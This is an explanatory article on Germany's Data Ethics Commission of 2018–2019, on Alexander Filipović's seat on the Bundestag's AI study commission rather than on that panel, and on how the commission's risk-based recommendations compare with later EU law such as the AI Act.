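# Alexander Filipović and Germany's Data Ethics Commission, 2018–2019

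## What was the Data Ethics Commission, and was Filipović a member?

The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) was a panel of 16 experts that advised Germany's federal government on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) from July 2018 to October 2019. Alexander Filipović, a Catholic social ethicist who taught in Munich at the time, was not a member. He sat instead on the AI study commission (Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz, 2018–2020) of the Bundestag, the German parliament.

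Filipović's name is not on the member list that the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) printed with the summary of its final report, the Opinion of 23 October 2019. The list, which dates from 10 October 2019, is the best evidence of who the members were. The German edition has the same 16 names.

A list from the last month would not show anyone who had served earlier and left, but Filipović is not on either of two earlier lists either. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission* page gives the original appointments of 18 July 2018, which match the final list except for one seat. Andrea Voßhoff, then the federal data protection commissioner, held that seat until Ulrich Kelber took it over when he became commissioner in January 2019, as Kelber recalled in *Alle meine Daten* (2019), a lecture he gave that November. The other list, from between those two, is in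 the Deutscher Bundestag's *Der externe Sachverstand der Bundesregierung im Geschäftsbereich des Bundesministeriums der Justiz* (2019), the government's answer to written questions from the liberal FDP.

That leaves one small gap, because three of the 16 seats belonged to institutions, which could send different people when needed, as the member Marit Hansen explained in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), an article in the computing journal *FIfF-Kommunikation*. These were the federal data protection commissioner, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv). Filipović's CV, the University of Vienna's *Prof. Dr. Alexander Filipović*, shows no post at any of them. It lists the AI study commission but not the Data Ethics Commission. A CV is weaker evidence than a member list, because people leave things off, but it would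 be odd to include one national commission on AI and omit another from the same years.

His seat on the parliamentary body is equally well documented in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a staffing list from June of that year. None of the Data Ethics Commission's members is on that list.

### Who Filipović is

Filipović was born in Duderstadt in 1975 and studied Catholic theology, communication science and German at Bamberg. His field is Christian social ethics, the branch of theology that examines whether institutions and social structures are just. He came to it through work on the media, with a doctoral thesis (Bamberg, 2006) on public communication in the knowledge society. In 2012 he completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at Münster. That thesis related Christian social ethics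 to pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that ties the meaning and worth of ideas to their practical consequences.

He was professor of media ethics at the Munich School of Philosophy from 2013 to 2021, throughout the life of both commissions. In February 2021 he became professor of Christian social ethics in the University of Vienna's Faculty of Catholic Theology. According to a more recent profile from the university, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Alexander Filipović*, he has been vice dean there since 2022 and was due to become dean in October 2026. He also advised the German Bishops' Conference from 2011 to 2021, and since April 2021 he has belonged to the Central Committee of German Catholics, the national body of lay Catholics.

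### The mandate

In their coalition agreement of early 2018, the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to set up a Data Ethics Commission that would, within a year, propose a framework for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, AI and digital innovation. The interior ministry and the ministry of justice and consumer protection shared the lead. In June 2018 they issued a list of questions about algorithm-based forecasts and decisions, AI, and data. The cabinet set up the commission on 18 July, and the members first met in early September.

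The members were to develop ethical guidelines for protecting the individual, preserving social cohesion and promoting prosperity. They were also to recommend how the state could implement and supervise such guidelines, suggesting legislation where needed. Kelber said afterwards that the questions held enough work for five to ten years, and the government had allowed one. The members handed over the Opinion, with its 75 recommendations, in Berlin on 23 October 2019, fifteen months after the cabinet decision and a little under fourteen after the first meeting. The co-chair Wendehorst (2024) gives the same date in her retrospective, *Datenethikkommission revisited*.

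The two ministries ran the secretariat, but the members wrote the report on their own authority. In its January 2019 answer to the FDP, the government said it would not evaluate the commission's ongoing work, because the commission was independent. The government would assess the final recommendations and take them into account where appropriate, so nobody was obliged to adopt them.

### The members

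The government told the FDP that it had looked for expertise, a spread of disciplines and a balanced membership, and had picked people who were either outstanding in their fields or represented important institutions. Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law, and Christiane Woopen, a professor of medical ethics, led the commission as co-spokespersons. The table groups all 16 members by background and lists the positions they held in October 2019.

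| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Law | Christiane Wendehorst (University of Vienna), Dirk Heckmann (Technical University of Munich), Mario Martini (Speyer), Rolf Schwartmann (Cologne University of Applied Sciences), Thomas Wischmeyer (Bielefeld) |
| Ethics and theology | Christiane Woopen (medical ethics, Cologne), Judith Simon (ethics in information technology, Hamburg), Johanna Haberer (Christian media studies, Erlangen-Nuremberg) |
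| Computing and data science | Sabine Sachweh (software engineering, Dortmund), Wolfgang Wahlster (AI, Saarland University), Christin Schäfer (founder of the data science firm acs plus) |
| Data protection authorities | Ulrich Kelber (federal commissioner), Marit Hansen (commissioner for the state of Schleswig-Holstein) |
| Industry and consumers | Dieter Kempf (president of the BDI), Klaus Müller (executive director of the vzbv) |
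| European Commission | Paul Nemitz (adviser in the department for justice and consumers) |

Few of the commission's members had thorough training in ethics, as Hansen, a computer scientist, noted in her account. She added that people with a legal background outnumbered those from any other discipline, which she thought suited an assignment largely about what the state should regulate. Far fewer members worked mainly in information technology. The mix of disciplines mattered in practice, she wrote, because lawyers, philosophers and programmers use the same words for quite different things.

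Haberer, a theologian on the commission, worked in the field closest to Filipović's. She was professor of Christian media studies and ran her university's institute for practical theology.

### How the commission worked

The members met every month for at least two days, usually behind closed doors in one of the two ministries. They did this unpaid, alongside their ordinary jobs. Hansen described the opening phase as the hard part. A group from so many disciplines needs time to learn how its members think, and the one-year deadline left little time for that.

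Three events were open to the public. The first, in February 2019, was a conference with invited speakers on self-determination and control by others in the age of AI. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission holds public round table* (2019) records the second, a discussion in May among people from Germany and abroad, where Gerd Billen, a state secretary at the justice ministry, called for thought about "drawing red lines" to limit the risks. The third was the handover of the Opinion in October. The members also went on a retreat of several days in July, where they argued through the draft recommendations.

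Hansen wrote that the members quickly agreed on general principles, but that this agreement broke down once they looked at details. They made more progress by choosing concrete scenarios and asking what should happen in each. Kelber recalled that advocates of freedom in medical research opposed advocates of patient privacy, and supporters of digital business opposed defenders of employees. He said the tone stayed respectful, though the sessions ran late into the evening towards the end.

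All the members adopted the recommendations by consensus. In the Datenschutzzentrum's *Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2019), the slides of a talk in Bremen, Hansen explained that members reworked a passage until everyone found it acceptable enough, and that nobody entered a dissenting vote. She also noted that not every member had worked through every topic to the end. The recommendations are therefore good evidence of what a broad group could accept, but they don't reliably show what any one of the 16 members personally thought.

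### Data governance and algorithmic systems

The government had asked separately about algorithmic decisions, AI and data. The members reorganised these three subjects into two, data and algorithmic systems, which explains much of the Opinion's vocabulary.

The commission used "algorithmic system" to mean software that calculates, recommends or decides, together with the people and organisation around it. AI is one kind of algorithmic system. Kelber explained in his lecture that the commission used the broader term because public debate focused on AI and machine learning, but ordinary algorithms raise the same ethical questions. If a computer refuses a bank customer a loan, the customer has much the same complaint whether the program learned its rules from data or a programmer wrote them.

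The second half of the definition, the people and the organisation, matters as much as the first. Hansen gave the example of a spam filter. Most people have no idea how theirs works, and it will sometimes misjudge a message. But if it moves suspect mail to a folder that the user checks now and then, the error is harmless, even though the code is no better. Equally, a decent program can be part of a bad system if it is used in an office where nobody has time to question its output. The commission therefore also distinguished decisions by how much a person contributes to them, from those a human makes with the help of a computed result to those the system makes alone.

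Data governance means the rules and duties that determine who may collect, use, share and control data. The commission's members started from where data come from and whom their use affects. Several parties may have a stake in the same data, such as the person they describe and the owner of the device that produced them. Under the commission's principles for handling such data responsibly, for example, anyone who processes data should be able to account for what they do with them, and the quality of the data should suit the purpose. The distinction between personal and non-personal data is especially important legally because data protection law applies only to personal data.

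Data governance and the regulation of algorithmic systems overlap, and the members saw them as two ethical debates that depend on each other. A hospital may obtain its patient records properly but feed them into a badly designed diagnostic program, or a well-designed program may run on records that nobody had the right to share.

### A government commission and a parliamentary one

The AI study commission was a different type of institution. The Bundestag created study commissions in 1969 so that its members could study large and difficult subjects with outside experts before deciding on them. Under the rules quoted in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2014), a chapter of the parliament's handbook, the Bundestag must set up such a commission if a quarter of its members demand one. Under the same rules, the parliamentary groups agree on who sits on it.

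The Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence held its first session on 27 September 2018, about three weeks after the Data Ethics Commission's. Half its members were politicians and half were outside experts, according to a press release from the Social Democratic group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*, 2018). There were 19 of each. INPUT Consulting (2020) counted 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups over two years.

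The day after that first session, the computer scientist Constanze Kurz, who had served on an earlier study commission, told an audience that a study commission advises only the Bundestag, whereas the Data Ethics Commission belonged to the government (Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich 2019, a transcript of the discussion published in *Künstliche Intelligenz*). She added that experts get their seats on a study commission with the backing of a parliamentary group. Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist and one of the 19, said that the FDP had proposed him although he belonged to no party. The Bundestag's staffing list places Filipović under the CDU/CSU group. Kurz stressed that such experts are formally independent, so the listing shows which group he sat with but doesn't indicate his views.

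The government appointed the Data Ethics Commission's 16 members, and they reported to it. They were experts and institutional representatives, none of them sitting members of parliament, and they could settle their differences in private. On the AI study commission, the experts had to work with politicians from every group in the Bundestag, from the Left Party to the far-right AfD.

According to Hansen, the Data Ethics Commission exchanged views with several panels, including the AI study commission, the government's Digital Council and a commission on competition law. She did not record who took part, so it is unknown whether Filipović did.

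## What did the commission's 2019 report recommend?

The first 35 of the Opinion's 75 recommendations concern data, and the other 40 concern algorithmic systems. The best-known proposal, from the second group, is that legal requirements should be stricter for algorithmic systems that could do more harm. Applying that rule requires some estimate of how much of a decision the system makes and how serious a mistake would be.

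### Three kinds of algorithmic decision

The Data Ethics Commission distinguished three degrees of machine involvement in decisions. In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides using information that an algorithm calculated. In an algorithm-driven decision, a person still decides, but the system's output leaves them little real freedom to choose. In an algorithm-determined decision, the consequences follow automatically and nobody considers the individual case.

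A loan application can involve any of the three kinds of decision. A loan officer who reads a credit score alongside payslips and an interview is making an algorithm-based decision. If the bank allows only five minutes per file and demands a written justification for every departure from the score, the decision becomes algorithm-driven, even though the officer still signs it. If a website rejects the applicant automatically, the decision is algorithm-determined.

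The middle category matters because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2019, a company could therefore argue that the article no longer applied once an employee had signed off. The commission thought systems that only advise or steer people could affect lives almost as much as fully automatic ones, and wanted extra safeguards for them. It also wanted to replace Article 22's general prohibition with more flexible rules graded by risk, which might have made some harmless automated decisions easier.

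### How to judge criticality

Criticality depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. To judge severity, the commission looked first at which rights were at stake, such as life, privacy or freedom from discrimination. It then considered how badly a mistake would hurt each person, including in ways that are hard to measure in money, and how many people it would hurt. The commission counted harm to society separately, because it can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals.

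The likelihood of harm depends partly on the system's role in the decision, which distinguishes the three kinds of decision. It also depends on how complex the decision is, what effects it has and whether anyone can reverse them. The same software may be more dangerous when the state or a company with great market power uses it.

The commission recommended that assessors examine the whole system, including the training data, the developers, and the people who use and correct it. It left the legislature to turn these factors into a single scheme for all sectors.

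### The five levels

The table shows the criticality pyramid. The examples come from the full Opinion, as Kelber presented them in his November 2019 lecture.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures; general product-quality rules still apply | The algorithm in a drinks machine |
| 2 | Some | Published risk assessment, transparency duties, after-the-fact checks | Prices that change with demand but are the same for every customer |
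| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possible licensing before use | Personalised prices |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, possible always-on oversight through a live interface | Credit assessment by companies with massive market power |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban | Autonomous weapons that kill without a human decision |

The commission presented several of these measures as options, writing that licensing "may be justified" at Level 3 and that regulators may need a live interface at Level 4. For most companies, the boundary between Levels 1 and 2 matters most, because the firmest duties begin at Level 2. Operators at that level would have to disclose that they use an algorithmic system and publish an assessment of its risks, covering the quality of the data and the system's error rates, if necessary for particular groups of people.

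A live interface would let a regulator watch a system while it runs, instead of requesting documents after something has gone wrong. At Level 4, operators might also have to publish the factors in the calculation, their relative weights and the data used. *How can accountability of AI and a high level of consumer protection* (2021), a study for the consumer federation vzbv, lists such always-on oversight among the policies that might be inconsistent with a proposed World Trade Organization rule on source code, unless they fit its general exceptions.

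The commission's example for the top of the pyramid was killing determined by an algorithm. Kelber stressed that this was quite different from software that only helps a person recognise objects.

### Credit scoring as an example

A company might score most of a country's borrowers and sell the scores to lenders. The potential harm is severe because a wrong score can prevent someone from getting a mortgage, and the scoring raises concerns about both privacy and discrimination. Millions of people are exposed. If the errors fall mainly on one neighbourhood or ethnic group, the damage goes beyond the individual refusals.

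Harm is also fairly likely if lenders follow the score almost automatically, which makes their decisions algorithm-driven. A lender can reverse a refusal, but by then the flat may have gone to another buyer. The scoring company's market power makes this worse, because an applicant who tries a second bank is judged on the same score. The result is Level 4, where the commission put credit assessment by companies of this kind.

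A small lender that uses its own score as one piece of evidence affects fewer people, and its rejected customers can go elsewhere. It would presumably belong at a lower level, but the criteria don't make clear whether that is Level 2 or Level 3.

The commission also recommended that borrowers be able to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the score, even if a human made the final decision, and in some cases for an explanation of their own result. Journalists and researchers could get certain information about the system too, with protection for the operator's interests, because they can find patterns that no single borrower would see.

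### The drinks machine and other objections

On the day the commission presented the Opinion, Bitkom (2019), the association of Germany's digital industry, complained that the commission had put nearly all algorithms under general suspicion. Its president, Achim Berg, pointed to route planning, weather forecasts and music recommendations, and said that assessing the risk of every algorithm was unnecessary and, given their number, impossible. In a longer statement the following April, Bitkom (2020) objected that nobody would come to trust digital technology if even the algorithm in a drinks machine was assigned a potential for harm.

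The commission used the drinks machine as an example of a system that needs no special measures, so the objection fails if taken literally. Kelber said he was baffled by talk of general suspicion, because the great majority of algorithms obviously belonged at Level 1. Wendehorst (2021), in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, likewise told her audience that most algorithmic systems needed no regulation.

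Bitkom also asked whether everything riskier than a drinks machine, the commission's example of a harmless system, would need supervision. This version of the objection is harder to answer, and the Level 2 example supports it to some extent. Shops have always raised prices when demand rises, but the commission thought that doing so by algorithm carried a risk of hidden discrimination, usually small but large enough to count. An online shop would therefore have to publish a risk assessment for an ordinary practice. Neither Kelber nor Wendehorst gave figures for how many systems would be exempt from these duties, which would depend on where the legislature drew the line.

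Bitkom was wrong to suggest that the commission had overlooked the likelihood of harm, which is one of the two parts of its test. It was more justified in saying that some levels are difficult to tell apart, especially Level 3 ("significant" harm) and Level 4 ("serious" harm). The small lender raises a similar doubt about Levels 2 and 3. Bitkom also wanted assessors to ask how often people make mistakes when they decide without an algorithm. A flawed system may still be better than the office it replaces, but the commission's summary of its criteria does not include that comparison.

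As an alternative, Bitkom outlined three tiers. The law would permit clearly harmless uses and ban clearly unacceptable ones. For uses in between, operators could go ahead if they took adequate safeguards, and uses covered by an industry code of conduct would be permitted as freely as harmless ones. Bitkom therefore accepted both grading by risk and outright bans. Its main disagreement with the commission was over the middle tier, where the commission gave public authorities a much larger role.

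Independent experts viewed the pyramid more favorably, though several doubted it would be easy to use. The Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a collection of comments for journalists, includes five of them. Anne Riechert, a professor of data protection law, called the approach sensible and detailed enough to use in practice. Tobias Matzner, who studies algorithms and society, agreed with the principle but wasn't sure that five simple levels could capture so much complexity. He noted that the commission itself had added special requirements for courts and online media.

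Christian Grimme, an information systems researcher, asked who would set the levels and whether the process would be democratic. He also asked whether inspectors should examine the algorithm or the data when a system learns from data. The commission wanted the whole system assessed, including both the algorithm and the data. It left the legislature to write the scheme, but did not name in its recommendations the body that would assign a particular system to a level.

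Matthias Kettemann, a specialist in internet regulation, thought the report very successful overall but regretted that legal questions had outweighed computer science. He thought the commission had given too little emphasis to how varied algorithms are and how impossible it is to predict their uses. Hansen, a member of the commission, had thought the number of lawyers suited a task about regulation, but that does not answer Kettemann's point. Developers often build a program for one purpose, adapt it for another and then combine it with other software, as Bitkom also observed. The commission's method can handle this because it classifies the use rather than the code, but it requires a new assessment whenever the use changes.

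### A European regulation and its supervisors

The commission recommended that the EU put these rules into a new Regulation on Algorithmic Systems, with general requirements for every sector, including on design, transparency, the rights of affected people and supervision. More specific EU and national laws would add detailed rules for fields such as medicine or finance. The commission also asked for a debate about the boundary between this regulation and the GDPR, since a system can injure or discriminate against people without processing any personal data. Five years later the EU adopted the AI Act, which also sets stricter duties for riskier systems.

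Kettemann welcomed the European approach but warned that rules for all sectors at once might remain very abstract. Bitkom wanted risk assessed sector by sector. The consumer federation vzbv was more willing to act on the proposals, and its *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019) turned them into tasks for European legislators. The federation's director had sat on the commission, so its support carries less weight than an outsider's.

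Under the proposed labelling duty, operators would have to disclose algorithmic systems from Level 2 upwards. They would also have to disclose a system at any level if people might mistake it for a human in an ethically troubling way. Kelber applied this second requirement to social bots, automated accounts that pose as people on social networks.

Grimme thought that labelling such accounts would achieve little. Someone who runs a bot to manipulate an election has no reason to label it and can operate from outside Europe. A platform can label only the bots it detects, and it might as well delete the dangerous ones. This is a strong argument against relying on labels to stop manipulation, but it applies less to a company that openly runs automated customer service and would obey the law.

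The commission preferred to leave supervision to existing authorities that know their sectors, and to give them more money, staff and technical equipment. A new national centre of competence for algorithmic systems would support them with technical and regulatory expertise. Companies and public bodies that run critical systems would have to name a contact person for the authorities. Consumer associations and competitors would be able to sue over breaches, so that enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on officials or individual victims.

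The commission also considered self-regulation with legal backing. An independent body, with civil society involved, would write an Algorithmic Accountability Code, and operators would have to declare whether they would comply.

### Public authorities and online media

The commission treated the state's systems as particularly sensitive. A public authority would need at least a comprehensive risk assessment before using one, and would still have to give reasons for its decisions in individual cases. This could rule out software too complex for officials to explain. The commission would allow algorithms to do only peripheral tasks in law-making and the courts. Matzner agreed about the courts, arguing that judges need social and historical knowledge as well as a thorough grasp of the facts.

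The commission wanted more automation in ordinary administration. It saw great potential in services and benefits, and thought German law on fully automated administrative acts was too restrictive. It was warier of systems that enforce rules perfectly. For example, a car that cannot exceed the speed limit would also hold back a driver taking an injured passenger to hospital. The commission therefore recommended that a human should generally be able to override such enforcement. It added that there is no general ethical right to break rules. Tobias Keber, a professor of media law, said the commission should have argued for this claim at length.

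The commission also made recommendations on media intermediaries, the platforms that select and rank what people read. It called a few of them gatekeepers to democracy because of their size. It wanted to require these platforms to offer users a balanced and unbiased selection of content, at least as an additional option, and was willing to consider licensing.

Kettemann foresaw legal difficulties, partly because the German states have powers over media regulation. He also criticised the full Opinion's passage on deleted posts. It would bar all social networks from permanently removing lawful content solely because it broke their own rules. He objected that a network for cat lovers would have to allow pictures of dogs. He thought such a duty defensible only for large, open networks that work almost like public spaces.

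### Liability

The commission rejected the idea of an "electronic person", a legal status that would make a highly autonomous system itself liable for damage. It considered the proposal ethically indefensible if based on a supposed equivalence between humans and machines. It also argued that using the status merely to create a new kind of company would solve none of the actual problems.

The commission recommended that operators be liable for autonomous systems much as employers are for staff. Under Section 278 of the German Civil Code, a party to a contract is responsible for the faults of the people it uses to carry out its obligations. Without a similar rule for machines, a bank might escape liability by replacing an employee with software, since software can't legally be at fault. In the commission's example, a bank that uses an autonomous system to check customers' creditworthiness should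 be liable to them at least to the same extent as if an employee had done the work.

The commission also thought the EU's product liability rules, which dated from the 1980s, very probably needed changing. It did not decide where the law should impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

### A say in data instead of ownership

The commission's recommendations on data begin by listing uses it considered indefensible, including total surveillance, addictive design and the deliberate exploitation of people's weaknesses. The commission argued that existing law could already stop many of these, but that authorities had done too little to enforce it, particularly against the largest companies. Matzner thought this enforcement gap had received too little attention.

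The more original recommendations concern data that several parties help to produce, which Wendehorst called co-generated data in her 2024 retrospective. The commission advised against making anyone the owner of such data. Many people can use the same data at once without using them up, and an exclusive right would shut out others who had contributed. The commission instead proposed specific rights. Depending on the case, a contributor could ask the company holding the data to stop using them, correct them or grant access to them. In very narrow circumstances, the contributor could also claim a share of the profits.

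Five factors would decide who gets such a right and how far it goes:

- how much the party contributed to producing the data
- how strong its legitimate interest in the right is
- how strong the opposing interests are, taking account of possible compensation or safeguards
- what the general public has at stake
- how power is distributed between the parties

A farmer's tractor might send data about the soil and the engine to its manufacturer. The farmer owns the tractor and produced the data by driving it, and may need the data to have it repaired or to switch to another supplier. The manufacturer may have trade secrets to protect, though it could remove some details or charge a fee. The public benefits from competition in repairs, and a single farmer has little bargaining power. These points favour giving the farmer access to the data, but they give much less support to a claim on the manufacturer's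 profits.

On this view, individuals' existing rights under the GDPR are a standardised version of the same idea. The commission extended the principle to companies and, to some degree, to groups. It also included non-personal data, which Matzner considered very important because analysts can combine seemingly impersonal data to identify an individual.

Keber and Bitkom both welcomed the commission's rejection of data ownership, but Bitkom disagreed with the commission about services that people get in exchange for their data. The commission wanted consumers to have a reasonable alternative, such as a paid version. Bitkom called that a disproportionate interference with business freedom and added that some people could not afford the version that collected less data.

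### Data trusts and access rights

The commission recommended funding research into data trusts, services that manage people's data or consents on their behalf, because rights are of little use to people who have no time to exercise them. Kelber suggested that related software could apply users' preferences automatically and spare them cookie banners. He also warned that a trustee that earned more by releasing data generously would be a nightmare for data protection. To prevent this, the commission wanted quality standards, certification and a ban on providers with their own interest in exploiting the data.

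The commission was more cautious about laws that would force companies to open their data. Access is most useful to companies that already have large stocks of data and the equipment to use them, so a general right could strengthen the companies it was meant to challenge. The commission preferred voluntary sharing, supported by incentives such as tax breaks. Within supply chains, it suggested that a company holding data should normally have to negotiate fair access with the businesses that had helped produce them. Any statutory access right should ideally apply to a single sector, and only after a full assessment of its effects on privacy, trade secrets, investment and market power.

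## How closely did EU law follow the report?

The EU adopted the Opinion's basic idea that duties should grow with risk, and did so in one regulation for all sectors, as the Data Ethics Commission had recommended. It departed from the Opinion mainly on enforcement. Under the AI Act of 2024, companies mostly check their own high-risk systems, whereas the Data Ethics Commission was willing to let authorities license such systems and monitor them in operation. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, knew about the Opinion's five levels, but there is little evidence that it modelled its draft on them.

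### From White Paper to regulation

The European Commission set out its plans in a White Paper in February 2020, four months after the Opinion. The paper, published in German as *Weissbuch Zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), names the Data Ethics Commission and summarises its five-level pyramid in one sentence. The next sentence mentions a Danish prototype for a data ethics seal and a voluntary certification scheme in Malta. The European Commission argued that such national efforts would fragment the single market unless the EU acted. It cited the pyramid as a reason to have a European law but did not adopt it as the design.

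It proposed only two classes for its own scheme, high risk and everything else. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where serious risks were likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. Hospital appointment software would not qualify, because that use is not risky enough. Dangerous uses in unlisted sectors would also be left out, apart from a few exceptions such as recruitment.

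Germany's governing parties doubted that two classes were enough. On 8 September 2020 their parliamentary groups tabled a motion, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), asking for a review of the question that took account of the recommendations of both the Data Ethics Commission and the AI study commission. They did not mention the five levels or ask for a particular number. They also wanted AI to face, in principle, no higher regulatory hurdles than other technologies. The document is a proposal from two groups and doesn't record a vote.

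The German federal government was more specific in its comments on the White Paper. It asked for more than two risk classes, based on how severe and how likely the harm was, and for no special controls on harmless applications. It doubted that existing law was enough for risks just below "high", and objected that the sector test would miss some risky uses. These positions are close to the Opinion's, and the comments use the same German term for potential for harm (*Schädigungspotenzial*). Yet the government cited neither the Opinion nor its five levels. It came closest when it remarked that proposals from other experts could inform the debate on governance. In the July 2018 outline of its AI strategy, it had promised to take up the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations.

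The consumer federation vzbv had already compared ten of the recommendations with German and European plans in its *Evaluierung* of April 2020. It rated two as partly implemented, five as barely implemented and three as not implemented. Those three were individual explanations of decisions, published risk assessments and a national competence centre. The federation's director had sat on the Data Ethics Commission, so it was grading how others had treated its own proposals. It also chose the ten itself, while the White Paper was still out for consultation. The ratings are more useful as a list of what consumer advocates found lacking than as a measure of the Opinion's success.

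The Europäische Kommission's draft law of April 2021, *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), dropped the two-class scheme. It banned some practices, imposed detailed duties on high-risk systems and required basic transparency for things like chatbots and deepfakes. Wendehorst compared the draft with the Opinion that July. She welcomed its general structure but warned that the similar pyramid and colours hid important differences. Companies would assess most high-risk systems themselves, and the people affected would have no right to an explanation and no way to enforce the rules. These gaps were real, although she was measuring the draft against her own report.

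The European Parliament and the member states closed some of these gaps before adopting the AI Act in 2024. They added a right to an explanation and a right to complain to an authority. Wendehorst had also asked why the ban on social scoring covered only public authorities, and why the bans on manipulation covered only physical or psychological harm. The final ban on social scoring also covers private companies, and the bans on manipulation cover other significant harm, such as financial loss.

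### The AI Act and the Opinion compared

| Subject | The Opinion (2019) | The AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All algorithmic systems | AI systems; software that only follows rules written by people is outside |
| Bans | Any system with untenable potential for harm | A fixed list of practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| High risk | General criteria, applied to each system | Listed uses and regulated products, with duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight |
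| Transparency | Labels and published risk assessments from Level 2 | Disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes and a few other cases; a public database of high-risk systems |
| Minimal risk | No special measures | Almost no duties; voluntary codes of conduct |
| Approval before use | Possible licensing by an authority | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider |
| Live oversight | Possible at Level 4 | None; authorities can demand documents and data |
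| People affected | Information about the system's logic, sometimes an individual explanation | An explanation of certain decisions; complaints to an authority |
| General-purpose models | No specific rules | Separate duties, stricter for the most powerful models |

The Data Ethics Commission gave autonomous weapons as its example of what to ban, but the AI Act does not cover them because it exempts military uses. The European Commission had already left them out of the White Paper.

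The fixed lists make the Act easier to apply than the pyramid. A company can look up its product instead of weighing half a dozen criteria, and nobody has to decide where "significant" harm becomes "serious". But the Act's high-risk list omits personalised prices, which the Opinion put at Level 3. A separate EU consumer law only requires online shops to tell customers when an automated decision has personalised the price. The European Commission can add uses to the list later, within limits.

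Conformity assessment comes from EU product safety law. The company that develops a high-risk system tests it against the Act's requirements, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. An outside body has to check only some biometric systems, and products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. A company that needed a licence would have to wait for an authority's approval, whereas under the Act the authority may never see the file unless it asks. This is quicker and cheaper, and it spares authorities many applications, but the company makes the first judgement itself and has the most to gain from a favourable one.

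The Act's closest equivalent to a live interface is the power to inspect a provider's documents and training data, remotely if necessary. High-risk systems must also keep logs. An authority can therefore reconstruct what went wrong, but it can't watch decisions as they happen.

The new right to an explanation covers decisions in most of the listed high-risk uses if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. This partly addresses one of vzbv's three complaints. Its complaint about publishing risk assessments still largely applies, because public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and report the results to an authority, but need not publish the full assessment.

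The Opinion's largest omission is general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Data Ethics Commission classified systems by use, and a model that can draft a contract, write code and answer medical questions has no single use to classify. The omission is understandable, since the Opinion appeared in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The European Commission's 2021 draft also had no rules for these models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Providers must now document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

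### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The AI Act covers a credit-scoring program only if it counts as AI. A program trained on past borrowers' data usually does, but a points table that bank staff wrote by hand does not.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. The Act exempts systems that do only minor preparatory work, but not if they profile people, as credit scoring does. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt.

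The scoring company must then manage risks, check its data for bias, keep records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and carry out its own conformity assessment. The lender must assess the effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants that it is using the system. An applicant who is refused can ask what part the system played and what the main reasons were.

The result is high risk, as in the Opinion, but market power makes no difference, so a dominant scoring agency and a small lender with its own model are in the same class. The agency avoids the licensing, live oversight and publication of weightings that it might have faced at Level 4. The small lender probably has to do more than it would have at Level 2.

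Two other developments bring the law closer to the Opinion. In December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely heavily on it. The ruling covers much of what the Data Ethics Commission called algorithm-driven decisions. Since November 2026, a revised EU directive on consumer credit has also entitled borrowers to ask for human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically.

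### Data and liability

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cases like the farmer's tractor. Users of a connected machine have free access to the data it produces and can pass the data to a repair firm. The manufacturer can protect its trade secrets and charge the repair firm reasonable compensation. The largest online platforms cannot receive data this way, which addresses the Data Ethics Commission's concern about strengthening companies that already have the most data. But the Act gives users a standard right in every sector, whereas the Opinion had preferred weighing each case and making rules for single sectors. The Act does not give users a share of the manufacturer's profits.

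The Data Governance Act of 2022 took up the idea of neutral data trustees. It required services that arrange data sharing to notify an authority and barred them from using the data for their own purposes. Seven months before the European Commission proposed the law, vzbv had rated this recommendation in its scorecard as barely implemented.

The EU did less on liability. The revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, which the German government had asked for in 2020. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult. The directive provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for losing a flat because of a wrong credit score.

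EU law has no counterpart to the Data Ethics Commission's proposal that operators be liable for autonomous systems as they are for staff. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The German government had never wanted much harmonisation in this area. In 2020 it argued that German liability law already protected victims well and that EU intervention could make it less coherent.

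### Where the law stands in December 2026

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

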